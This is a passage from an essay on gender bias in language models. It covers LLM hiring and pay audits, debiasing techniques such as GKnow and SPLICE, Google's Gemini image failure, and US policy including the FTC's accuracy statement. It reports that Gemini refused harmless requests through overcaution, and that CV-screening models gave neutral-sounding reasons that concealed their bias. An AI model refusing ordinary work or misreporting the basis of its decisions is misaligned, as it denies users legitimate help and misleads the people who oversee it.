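An average may also be correct only because of past exclusion. If managers kept women off the most interesting projects for years, women may really have less of the experience that the CV score is supposed to measure. The cause of this gap doesn't affect the accuracy of the prediction, and a defender of using the average can add that a company filling a post today didn't create the gap. But a woman who is turned down also misses experience that would have raised the average, so the company helps to maintain the difference it cites as its reason. Whether the company should take on the burden of ending this is a question about responsibility, which the accuracy of the average doesn't settle.

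Better evidence about the individual weakens the case further. With two scores, w rises to 0.75 and the gap between the man's estimate and the woman's falls from 1.6 points to 1. With ten scores, the gap would be only a quarter of a point. An employer who can set a work sample or phone a former manager therefore gains little from using the group average. The defender replies that tests cost money and that a company with 5,000 applications can't interview everyone. This is a fair point about the first round of selection, but language models have made it cheaper to read a whole CV carefully.

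Some people object to judging a person by a group average even when the average is correct and no better information is available, because they think everyone has a claim to be judged on their own record. One difficulty is that interpreting a record also requires generalising. Employers count a degree in an applicant's favour because people with that degree have usually done well, though this applicant may be an exception. If judging people as individuals meant ignoring every generalisation, employers would have to ignore qualifications too.

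The claim makes more sense if it is about which generalisations to use. The applicant earned the degree and can add to her record by doing good work, but nothing she does will change the figure of 66 that the company attaches to her. If many employers buy the same software, even a small deduction for gender will disadvantage the same people throughout their careers, whereas a quirk of one employer affects an applicant's chances at only one job.

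Facts about groups are still relevant in some cases. The lower starting dose of the sleeping pill Ambien for women applies an average to individuals, but it is for the patient's own benefit, and a doctor can adjust it later. Hiring is different because applicants compete, so using the average helps one person at another's expense. In the earlier example of the unfair entrance test, knowing the applicants' gender corrected an error that had held the women back. So using gender is not objectionable in itself, though anti-discrimination law often restricts it in hiring.

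### What the PNAS study found

The argument so far concerns an employer who calculates correctly. Researchers can check whether language models behave like that employer by running paired tests, which change only the gender signal in an input and compare the outputs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes a typical measure:

callback gap = (share of men's CVs that get a "yes" − share of women's CVs that get a "yes") × 100

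If a model answers yes for 62% of the men's versions and 65% of the women's, the gap is −3 percentage points. The audit used 48,048 pairs of CVs for each of 13 models, enough to make a gap of about 0.6 points statistically detectable, so the size of a gap matters as well as its significance.

*Automating inequality?*, published in the journal PNAS on 16 November 2026, is the broadest recent test. It covers two steps that applicants may go through: software writing their CVs and other software scoring them (Bot Mutiny, *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*, 2026). Six models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations, an average of 60 for each model and occupation. The project's registered plan (Elass, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, 2024) had three versions of the request: one identified the job seeker as a woman, one as a man, and one did not specify gender.

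Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that when the models wrote CVs, they more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a separate program still correctly identified whether a CV was meant for a man or a woman in 81% of cases.

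Leaving out the name therefore doesn't make a CV anonymous to a program, and this is also true of CVs written by real people. According to Pursuit's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*, women use verbs such as "assist", "learn" and "need" significantly more than men, and models can connect these differences with gender. Amazon had the same problem with the verbs "executed" and "captured".

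The models then scored the CVs for suitability. In occupations where women hold no more than 10% of jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. In occupations where women hold more than 80%, they had an advantage about as large. Across all 98 occupations, the two effects almost cancelled out. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches at Toulouse Business School, said in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that a model can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation, and that this may explain why earlier studies contradicted each other.

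A difference of 2.7% is small, but many applicants have scores close to the cut-off. In a simulated selection for the most male occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through the first round. Part of the difference came from the wording of the CVs and part came directly from the stated gender, since the models could score the same CV differently when the researchers changed only the applicant's gender.

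Instructing the models did not help much. Asking for gender neutrality changed very little, and asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, regardless of occupation. The experiments were in English, used the American labour market as their reference, and didn't follow any real applicants.

In an abstract of the project from two years earlier, which had the same title as the registered plan, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) said that leading models "discriminate against women", especially in male-dominated occupations. The published results still show discrimination against women in male-dominated jobs, but not on average.

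### Are the models estimating ability?

A defender could say that the models have done what the formula recommends. The sizes of the gaps are not absurd. With a weight of 0.6 on a score of 80, a gap of 2.7%, or 2.2 points, would be right if women's average ability in that job were about 5.4 points below men's.

The gaps follow the share of women in each occupation, but that share doesn't measure how good those women are, as the calculation about top engineers showed. If a woman applies with a CV identical to a man's, the shortage of other women in the job is no reason to rate her lower. A model that does so is using the small number of women in the job as if it were a measure of their ability.

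The proportions of men and women in a job could conceivably indicate something relevant, such as how long people stay. If women left a male-dominated trade sooner than men, an employer might take that into account. But predicting how long someone will stay is different from rating their suitability, and if women leave because colleagues treat them badly, the employer could address the treatment instead.

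The defence can be tested more directly. In the formula, the group average loses weight as evidence about the individual improves, so a model using gender to fill in missing information should rely on it less when a CV contains more. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a paper about hiring in Japan, describes JobFair, an earlier audit with real anonymised CVs. The gender gaps there stayed much the same when the researchers changed the CVs' contents. In the PNAS study, the models wrote less stereotyped CVs when given detailed information about education and experience, but the gap in scoring remained. Neither result is conclusive, since a longer CV isn't necessarily more reliable, but both count against the idea that the models were making the best estimate they could.

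*Computer says 'no'* (2023), an early audit of ChatGPT, provides the best evidence on the other side. It found gender gaps only in certain occupations and with certain working hours, and compares this to statistical discrimination by human employers. The pattern was clearer for ethnicity. Applicants from the minority group scored 1.2 points lower than others when the job required good Dutch and 2.0 points lower when it required very good Dutch, as if ChatGPT had used ethnicity to estimate their language skills. However, simple stereotyping would also produce a gap that appears only in some jobs. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to add a certificate of fluent Dutch to the applications and see whether the gap disappears.

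### Audits in which women did better

Several other audits found that models favoured women. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs matched to the profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more suitable. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so neither gender had the better CVs overall. The models chose women more often in all 70 professions, although for carpenters the difference was too small to be sure of. Larger models and models that reason before answering were no less likely to favour women than the others.

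When the models rated one CV at a time, the advantage for women almost disappeared. Most models also tended to choose whichever candidate came first. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned about men and women, and the swap is essential.

JobFair also found that seven of ten models scored male candidates significantly lower in at least one of three industries (healthcare, finance and construction). VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a randomised experiment with five models and about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models favoured women over men with the same qualifications but put Black men at a disadvantage. An audit that reported only the average for men would have missed that the disadvantage fell mostly on Black men.

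In Mexico, the gender the model favoured depended on the job. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) created more than 14,000 CVs in six occupational categories and changed only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs for truck driving jobs scored higher when presented as men's, and men's CVs for nursing and primary school teaching jobs scored higher when presented as women's. These results match the PNAS study. But the model also favoured women for chief financial officer, a job men usually hold, so the share of women in a job can't fully explain the results.

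An audit can also find an equal split between men and women when the models aren't comparing the candidates. *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation* asked three models to assign one of two equally qualified nurses, a man and a woman, to each task. The models chose the man in exactly 50% of technical and educational tasks, but only because they chose "Candidate A" in all 288 cases and the man was Candidate A half the time.

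The nursing audit did find one effect of gender. In intimate care, changing the patient from a woman to a man led the models to replace a female nurse with a male one 57 times, and never the reverse. Many patients would probably approve, since the choice concerns their privacy rather than the nurses' ability. But staff can ask a patient who is awake, and some patients will prefer the more experienced nurse.

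### Advice about pay

Facts about groups most plausibly justify treating individuals differently in salary advice, because men and women with comparable qualifications earn different amounts on average. If a woman asks what an employer is likely to offer her, a lower figure than a similarly qualified man would be given might be an accurate forecast.

In the PNAS study, the models recommended salaries 1.6% lower for women when the request stated the applicant's gender, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with an especially large pay gap, the difference reached about $186. Carrasco Farré points out that the average difference is far smaller than the real pay gap, so the models were not simply copying it.

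But most people who ask a model for advice about pay want to know what they should ask for, and following the advice can make it accurate. Suppose a model suggests that a man ask for $5,000 and a woman ask for $4,921, and the employer agrees to both requests. The model's figures now match what the two are paid, but only because they followed its advice. The woman can't tell that the model would have suggested more to a man unless she also asks the question as a man.

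The advice depended on how the applicant's gender was conveyed. When the researchers used male and female first names instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, while GPT 5.4 tended to recommend more for women. How researchers draw attention to the name may also matter. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) made three salary requests for each applicant, with the same complete profile but different instructions about what to consider. One was for a salary "based on the name only". The paper treats that request as a stress test because it may encourage the model to use the name and because people rarely ask for advice that way.

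*Interactive* (Scripps News, October 2026) reported on Harvard and MIT research that analysed 86,000 AI responses and found that the same candidate got very different salary advice depending on gender. *AI negotiation advice steers women toward caregiving benefits* (Wilson, 2026), which apparently describes the same research, adds that models set lower salary targets for women and directed them towards benefits for carers.

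The caregiving advice shows that a true fact about a group can still be a poor basis for advising an individual. Women do more unpaid care than men on average, so advice that assumes a woman has caring responsibilities will often be useful. But it won't help a woman with nobody to look after, and a father who would like the same benefits may never hear of them. An employer with thousands of CVs may have trouble getting better information about each applicant, but a chatbot can ask the person it is talking to.

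### Could one fact explain all this?

The findings point in different directions:

| Test | Who did better |
|---|---|
| PNAS study, scores in jobs with at most 10% women | Men |
| PNAS study, scores in jobs with more than 80% women | Women |
| Rozado, choice between two CVs | Women, in nearly every profession |
| Rozado, one CV at a time | Women, by a negligible margin |
| Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, truck drivers | Men |
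| Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, chief financial officers | Women |
| PNAS study, recommended pay | Men, on average |

No single fact about men and women explains all the results in the table. If women were better workers in general, they shouldn't lose points as truck drivers. If men were better at jobs held mostly by men, the models Rozado tested shouldn't have chosen women more often for those jobs too.

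The factual view is consistent with differences between jobs, since men could be better at some jobs and women at others. It is also consistent with higher scores and lower pay for women, because employers might underpay good workers. Disagreement between models about the same job is much harder to explain. GPT 5.4 and the other five models were advising people in the same labour market, so they can't all have been right about what a woman should ask for. Women's ability also doesn't change depending on whether a model reads one CV or compares two.

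These disagreements are easier to explain on the value view, because developers train their models differently. Apsel and Jones suggested that post-training can suppress associations that models learned from text. This might happen more when a model must choose directly between a man and a woman, as in Rozado's audit, because gender then stands out. This is a guess, though, and nobody has traced any of these gaps to a particular decision by a developer. The audits also used different models, CVs and countries, so some of the variation may come from the experiments.

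None of the audits can show that a model's preference was correct, either, because the applicants were mostly invented and have no job performance to measure. To show that a lower score for women was factually justified, researchers would need to follow real men and women with equivalent CVs into the same job, measure their work without relying on a biased manager, and find that the women did worse by about the amount the model had deducted.

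## Can stereotypes be removed without losing facts about gender?

A language model needs to associate "mother" with women, or it will write sentences like "my mother lost his keys". It doesn't need to associate "nurse" with women. Being able to delete the second association and keep the first would support the view that stereotypes are values people put into models and can take out. If deleting stereotypes always damaged the model's accurate associations about gender, defenders of the factual view could argue that both are part of the same knowledge. That still wouldn't make the stereotypes true, because a model can store accurate and inaccurate associations in the same place.

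"Facts about gender" can mean definitions, such as that mothers are female, or statistics, such as the share of nurses who are women. Most of the experiments test only definitions.

### The claim that "bias is meaning"

The 2016 draft by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan made the strongest claim that stereotypes can't be separated from facts about gender. In the Princeton CITP blog post announcing it, *Language necessarily contains human biases*, Narayanan argued that debiasing a model "necessarily harms meaning". Bryson explained in the comments that a word's meaning is just the expectations people have about its use. On this view, if English speakers expect "she" to follow "nurse", a program without that expectation is missing part of the word's meaning. The draft therefore proposed leaving what the program has learned about language intact and adding a separate component to control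 how the program acts on it, much as people learn not to act on their implicit biases.

The computer scientist Hal Daumé objected that being male is correlated with being a doctor but isn't part of what "doctor" means. If "meaning" covers every correlation, the claim that bias is meaning is true by definition, and the experiments add nothing to it. Bryson conceded that it may be "going too far to say that all bias is meaning", but kept the definition of meaning.

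Schmidt, a cultural historian, replied to the draft in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* (2016), a post on the blog Sapping Attention. Schmidt objected that similarity between lists of numbers isn't the same as meaning, and also worried about the practical effect of the draft's call to involve ethicists and cognitive scientists in removing prejudice. Schmidt argued that telling engineers to consult ethicists before they change an embedding would, in practice, mean telling them to do nothing, and that nobody needs an ethicist to see that a job-recommendation program should be debiased. But Schmidt agreed that biased embeddings are sometimes useful, and thought the draft could mean only that people should correct an embedding when they use it, not before they publish it.

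Daumé's objection seems right for people. "The doctor finished her shift" is ordinary English, while "my mother lost his keys" sounds like a mistake, so speakers evidently treat the two kinds of association differently. Experiments are needed to show whether a model does so internally.

### Subtracting gender from word embeddings

The first well-known method for removing stereotypes dates from the same year. It is now mainly of historical interest because chatbots no longer rely on one fixed list of numbers per word, but later methods use the same geometry.

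Bolukbasi and colleagues began with ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word's numbers from the other's. They then found the single direction that accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences. Using several pairs reduces the influence of odd cases, such as "man" in "oh man!". Scaled to length 1, this is the gender direction, g. For every word w that should be neutral, they calculated:

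new w = w − (w · g)g

Here w · g, calculated in the same way as the similarities in the first section, measures how far the word lies along the gender direction. In the toy embedding from the first section, "he" was (0.6, 0.8) and "she" was (−0.6, 0.8). The difference is (1.2, 0), so g is (1, 0). For "nurse", which was (−0.28, 0.96), the steps are:

- w · g = (−0.28 × 1) + (0.96 × 0) = −0.28
- new w = (−0.28, 0.96) − (−0.28, 0) = (0, 0.96)
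- scaled back to length 1, this is (0, 1)

"Nurse" now has a similarity of 0.8 with both "she" and "he", compared with 0.936 and 0.600 before. "Nurse" and "engineer" are now both (0, 1), so the toy embedding can no longer distinguish the two jobs. A real embedding with 300 numbers per word has 299 other directions in which the two words can differ.

Words such as "mother" have to keep their gender when stereotypes are removed. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions and their own judgement to list 218 words that are gendered by definition, and a program extended the list to 6,449 words in the full vocabulary. They acknowledged that some choices were subjective. For example, the embedding has one entry for "nursing", which can mean a profession open to anyone or breastfeeding, which is not. People therefore had to decide which associations counted as facts before a program could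 remove the others.

An optional further step made pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" equally close to neutral words such as "babysit". A small drawback is that this step also erases differences in meaning unrelated to the stereotype. "Grandfather" can be a verb meaning to exempt existing cases from a new rule, while "grandmother" has no such use. Bolukbasi and colleagues offered a gentler version for people who want to keep such distinctions.

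The main method appeared to work well. The share of generated analogies that most crowd workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, and scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed. But the method also removes statistical information, because it deletes the gender associations of every gender-neutral word. For occupations, those associations had closely tracked women's real share of the jobs. Bolukbasi and colleagues recognised that these statistics might be useful in some applications, but recommended erring on the side of neutrality.

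The method also left much of the stereotype in place. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men and the 500 that had leaned most towards women, and used a program to sort the debiased versions into two clusters without giving it gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A second program, trained on 1,000 debiased words, predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. Guessing would give 50% in both tests.

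Adding a third number to the toy embedding shows how this can happen. Suppose that after the subtraction "nurse" is (0, 0.8, 0.6) and "engineer" is (0, 0.8, −0.6), while "he" and "she" both have a third number of zero. Both jobs are equally close to both pronouns, but they still differ in the third number. If "receptionist" also has a positive third number, it would stay close to "nurse". Gonen and Goldberg found this in the real embedding, where "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens CVs could therefore still learn to prefer words typical of men's CVs, as Amazon's did.

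Some of the clustering is probably harmless. The words that leaned most towards men included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", and those that leaned most towards women included "bra" and "breastfeeding". Sports words share a topic, whatever anyone thinks about gender. But men's names also remained closer to career words and women's names to family words, which is harder to explain by topic.

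People who edit text instead of embeddings have a similar problem, as the gender-stripped CVs in the PNAS study showed. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) replaced the explicitly male words in 8,992 letters with female ones, and programs could still identify the applicant's gender with up to 68% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because 69% of the letters were about men and answering "man" every time would have been slightly more accurate.

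### What the GKnow study removed

Bolukbasi and colleagues used a list to protect words that are gendered by definition. A language model has no such list, so researchers have to find out whether it handles definitions and stereotypes separately. Veloso and Schütze (2026) tested this in *GKnow* with two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B.

Veloso and Schütze use "factual gender" for gender that is part of a word's meaning, and "stereotypical gender" for gender that people merely assume. The prompt "The sister is nice, isn't" tests factual gender, because it should continue with "she". A model that continues "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she" is relying on a stereotype. Other prompts test which gender a model assigns to, say, a "nurturing person". Veloso and Schütze count first names as factual, which they acknowledge is debatable. They used 6,992 of the 91,490 prompts in the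 full collection.

The researchers first looked for circuits, which are small parts of a model's internal network that can do a task almost as well as the whole model, in this case at least 80% as well. They then tried each circuit on the other tasks. In Llama 3.1, circuits for stereotyped prompts recovered between 83% and 100% of the model's performance on the matching factual prompts, while circuits for factual prompts recovered between 42% and 75% on stereotyped ones. The model seems to use many of the same components for both, although stereotyped answers may need additional ones.

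Next they removed individual neurons, the small units that each pass on one number. To measure each neuron's influence, they raised its value from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and added up the effect on the probability of the stereotyped answer. They then set the 10 or 50 most influential neurons to zero, a technique other researchers had recommended for debiasing. The table shows the share of prompts for which the model gave the expected answer the higher probability. The expected answer is the stereotype in the stereotyped rows and the correct gender in the factual rows.

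| Model and prompts | Before | 10 neurons removed | 50 neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, stereotyped | 78.8% | 77.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1, factual | 100% | 98.9% | 89.6% |
| OLMo, stereotyped | 77.5% | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| OLMo, factual | 98.9% | 97.3% | 93.4% |

With 50 neurons removed, Llama 3.1 gave far fewer stereotyped answers. It mostly replaced them with neutral words such as "they", which is arguably what a debiased model should say about a nurse. But it also stopped giving the expected answer to about one in ten factual prompts. In roughly half of these cases it chose the opposite gender, such as "he" for a sister, and in the rest it chose a neutral word. In OLMo, the share of stereotyped answers fell by 11 percentage points and the share of correct factual answers fell by 5 or 6.

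Two control experiments make the result more convincing. Removing 50 neurons at random changed almost nothing, so the damage doesn't come from removing neurons in general. Veloso and Schütze then removed only neurons that had been influential for stereotyped prompts and not for factual ones. No preferred answer changed, so the neurons that mattered for stereotypes also mattered for facts.

The damage went beyond gender. Removing just five neurons from OLMo made pronouns appear less than half as often among the model's ten most likely next words for the stereotyped pronoun prompts. Verbs appeared more often, even though a verb can't correctly complete a prompt such as "The nurse is nice, isn't".

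Veloso and Schütze conclude that stereotypes and factual gender are "severely entangled". Their additional results suggest that the loss of factual accuracy depends a good deal on the method. When they set 50 neurons in Llama 3.1 to their average values instead of zero, stereotyped answers fell by 10 points and correct factual answers by only 1. In OLMo, doing this to 10 neurons gave the same result, but doing it to 50 lowered correct factual answers by 26 points and stereotyped answers by 16. A developer might find a setting that removes some stereotypes with little loss of factual accuracy, but the same setting may not suit another model.

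These results are a reason for caution about claims of successful debiasing. Removing 50 neurons from OLMo lowered its share of stereotyped completions on StereoSet, an older stereotype test, from 68% to 63%. A developer who ran only that test would report progress and miss the new errors about sisters and fathers. Telling models to avoid bias can cause a similar hidden loss of accuracy, since it made them worse at factual questions in Wang and colleagues' tests.

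GKnow is less relevant to the wider dispute over facts and values because it covers only facts about English words. It doesn't show whether a debiased model would lose the fact that 17% of British engineers are women.

### Separating the two by direction

A single neuron can contribute to both a fact and a stereotype even if the model represents the two separately in some other way. A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons, so two directions can differ even when they involve the same neurons. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) uses this difference between directions to develop a method called SPLICE.

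In a simplified example, the stereotype direction is s = (1, 0) and the direction for factual gender is f = (0.6, 0.8). The two overlap. A word with one unit of each is at s + f = (1.6, 0.8). Ordinary subtraction removes everything along s and leaves (0, 0.8), which also deletes the 0.6 that belonged to the fact. SPLICE treats the word as one unit of s plus one unit of f, drops the first and keeps the second, leaving (0.6, 0.8). (The real method first rescales the data, and gets its directions from how the model's numbers vary with stereotype and factual scores.)

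The method can't work if s and f are the same direction, because removing one would remove the other. If bias were identical to meaning, as the 2016 draft put it, every attempt would fail this way.

Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models sentences about jobs to continue. Each job had a stereotype score, high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The table shows how much a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" in Llama 3 8B. A value of 1 means no effect. SAL and LEACE are two earlier removal methods.

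| Score that rises by one unit | No removal | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Factual gender | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed the stereotype and slightly reversed it. SPLICE kept much more of the factual gender than the others, though it still lost some. In two Llama 2 models, it increased the effect of factual gender by more than 50%.

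This is good evidence that the entanglement in GKnow is not total. However, SPLICE changes only the last stage of the model's processing, and Holstege and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in the middle layers. SPLICE also requires people to score words for stereotype and fact in advance, as Bolukbasi and colleagues needed their list.

### The Gemini pictures

Developers can also try to control a model's outputs without changing what it has learned. The best-known failure of this approach, Google's Gemini app, mainly involved ethnicity rather than gender. In February 2024 Google added a feature that generated pictures of people. According to Gizmodo (2024), it produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to generate images of white people. Google paused the feature about three weeks after launch, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*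 (2024) reported, and published an explanation the next day.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the errors. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests that it mistook for sensitive ones.

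Raghavan defended the original aim. He said that people who ask for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may well want to see a variety of people, but that those who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. This is close to the third view. The first kind of request doesn't specify who should appear, so Google had to choose a default, but the second kind is specific enough for the result to be wrong. A rule that put women in half of all pictures would have the same flaw. It might suit "draw an engineer", but it would misrepresent the US Senate in 1850, which had no women.

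Google attributes the problem to a preference for variety that Gemini applied where it shouldn't have. Its account doesn't suggest that Gemini had lost any historical knowledge, so the case isn't evidence that facts and stereotypes are stored together. Critics are also wrong to use it to show that debiasing destroys knowledge. It does show that a company can leave a model's knowledge intact and still get historically false results.

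### Changing the model or changing what it does

The 2016 draft recommended changing a program's behavior rather than its knowledge. The simplest way is to instruct the model, but instructions can overcorrect, as they did in Kazemi and colleagues' film scripts. They can also stop working when the task becomes more realistic.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four anti-bias instructions on models screening CVs. In simple tests, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added a company's name, a description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, despite the instructions. The differences favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for their decisions, so their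 explanations didn't reveal the bias.

Editing the models internally worked better. Karvonen and Marks found the average positions of texts about men and texts about women along a gender direction, then moved every CV to the midpoint between them. They did the same for race. The remaining bias was usually under 1% and always below 2.5%. Setting these directions to zero instead left some models, such as Gemma 3, unable to give valid answers. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by less than 0.5% in two of the models and by 1 to 3.7% in the Gemma 3 models.

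That exam doesn't test factual gender, so the edited models might do badly on GKnow's prompts. This would matter a great deal in a chatbot that also writes stories and translates letters, but hardly at all in a program that only screens CVs, which doesn't need an applicant's gender. Editing a model also requires access to its internals, which an employer who rents a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

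Further training also changes the model itself, and it can weaken unrelated abilities. *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment* (2025) found that training models on large sets of examples against gender stereotypes caused the models to forget other things, and the more they forgot, the worse they did on other tasks. Common techniques for preventing forgetting often didn't help much.

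For a general-purpose chatbot, the draft's advice therefore looks sensible even if its theory of meaning is wrong. The same model may have to report how many nurses are women and then write a story about a nurse, and deleting the association between nurses and women could improve the story but spoil the factual answer. But whatever controls the output has to distinguish between these kinds of request, which Gemini's tuning failed to do. Google's rewriting method for translation includes such a check.

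## Who decides what a model should say: developers' rules and the law

When a user asks a model to draw an engineer without specifying a gender, the result depends on a choice by the developer. The developer can set a default or let the model draw what it has learned to, which for several image generators meant a man nearly every time. Companies have mostly made these choices on their own. Since 2025 the American government has challenged some of these decisions, arguing that correcting a model's outputs for the sake of equality may make them less truthful.

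### Four possible defaults

| Default | Best reason for it | Best reason against it |
|---|---|---|
| Match the real proportions | Anyone can check the results against official statistics | Someone still has to pick the country, the year and the definition of the job |
| Show men and women equally | It needs no statistics and favours neither gender | It misrepresents the job to people who want to see who does it |
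| Serve the user's purpose | A report on the workforce and a school poster need different pictures | The model has to guess the purpose and may guess wrong |
| Ask the user | The person who will use the picture makes the value choice | It takes time, and automated tasks often have nobody to answer |

Matching the real proportions, which looks like the neutral option, is possible only where those proportions have been measured. Official statistics give women's share of British engineering jobs, but not their share of people who are calm in a crisis or of engineers on a space station in 2200. The developer needs another rule for requests like these.

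An equal split may mislead people less than one would expect, as the experiment with pictures of parliaments suggested. But it would be a poor way to illustrate an article about the shortage of women in engineering, because the pictures would hide the shortage.

Serving the user's purpose is closest to what a human illustrator would do, and it is probably the best default when the request contains a clue to that purpose. But it makes the developer's decision harder to check. Suppose 30% of requests come from people who want to show the British workforce, where women hold 17% of engineering jobs. The model matches that figure for them and draws an even split for everyone else. Women will then make up (0.3 × 17) + (0.7 × 50) = 40.1% of the engineers. An auditor who sees only the total can't tell whether the model served both groups well or drew about 40% women for everybody.

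Asking users what they want avoids guessing, but someone who wants one picture for a birthday card may find the question irritating, and a program that orders 500 illustrations overnight can't answer it. A sensible approach would be to follow any purpose the user states, ask when the answer matters and somebody is there to give it, and otherwise apply a default that the company has published. Users could then at least find out which rule produced their picture.

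### What developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents about how their models should behave. Under the December 2025 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, the model should answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources", a passage the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) quotes in a letter to the government. The model shouldn't pursue an agenda of its own or steer users by leaving out relevant facts. It should also apply the same standards in similar cases, and shouldn't favour anyone because of a protected trait such as gender unless the law or an explicit instruction requires it.

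Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and prefer neutral words to loaded ones, but say plainly what the evidence shows when the evidence is clear. Companies that build products on Claude can change many of its default behaviours, but they can't have it discriminate illegally against their users.

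Both documents fit the view that the right answer depends on the question. A model that follows either of them should give the official figure when someone asks what share of engineers are women. Neither document sets a proportion of men and women for pictures or stories, so all four defaults remain open. The fairness rules don't determine which default to use, because "the same standard" could mean giving each gender an equal chance of appearing or consistently matching each job's workforce.

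The documents describe what developers want, but models' outputs don't always match. In the PNAS study, prompting models to be gender-neutral hardly changed how they scored CVs. Publishing the rules is still useful because people can compare a model's outputs with what its developer promised, and the American dispute is largely about such promises.

### Two presidential orders

President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025, which covers only what the government buys. It bars federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). The order gives the example of an unnamed model, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures. It requires models to be truthful when users want facts, and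 forbids developers to deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

The order also names ideas that the administration objects to, including unconscious bias and systemic racism. Three campaign groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026), accept that the order may well be lawful, since a government can generally choose what it buys. (EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, campaigns for civil liberties online.) They object to applying the same approach to everyone else.

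On 11 December 2025 Trump signed a second order, aimed at state laws. It told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC had 90 days to do this, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, but published its proposal on 1 July 2026, almost four months late.

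### The FTC's argument

The FTC (2026) approved the proposal by two votes to none. The commission had only two members at the time, both Republicans, because Trump had dismissed the two Democrats in March 2025, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* explains. The fullest accounts of the reasoning are PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) and a critique by a law firm, ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026). In outline, it runs:

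1. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions.
2. AI companies lead consumers to believe that their systems aim for the best answer that current technology and resources allow.
3. Consumers rely on this. The FTC cites a Forbes column, itself based on Anthropic research, for the figure that over 90% of users don't check AI answers any further.
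4. A company that deliberately makes its system give worse answers for the sake of another aim, and doesn't tell consumers, is therefore likely to deceive them.
5. Obeying a state law is no excuse. Where a state law requires such deception, federal law overrides it.

The FTC exempts ordinary hallucinations, meaning false answers that result from a model's technical limits. It also exempts cybersecurity measures and limits on speech that the Constitution doesn't protect. Companies may pursue aims other than accuracy if they say so prominently and keep saying so, but a sentence in the terms of service won't be enough. By that standard, publishing a long document such as the Model Spec might not be enough either, since few consumers will read it.

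One of the FTC's examples is a company that, without telling users, trains its model to correct what the developers consider "historical injustices" in the facts. The argument is strong for cases like this. If a company advertised its chatbot as accurate but secretly trained it to say that half of British engineers were women, it would be misleading people, even with good intentions, about a figure they could otherwise have looked up.

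Pictures are harder to judge. Stable Diffusion's images, for example, showed far too few women as engineers. A developer who raised their share to the real one in six would make the images reflect the workforce more accurately, so the FTC should have no objection, even if the developer's motive was equality. The test in step 4 is whether a change makes the output worse. If the developer raised the share to one in two, the answer would depend on what the user wants the pictures for.

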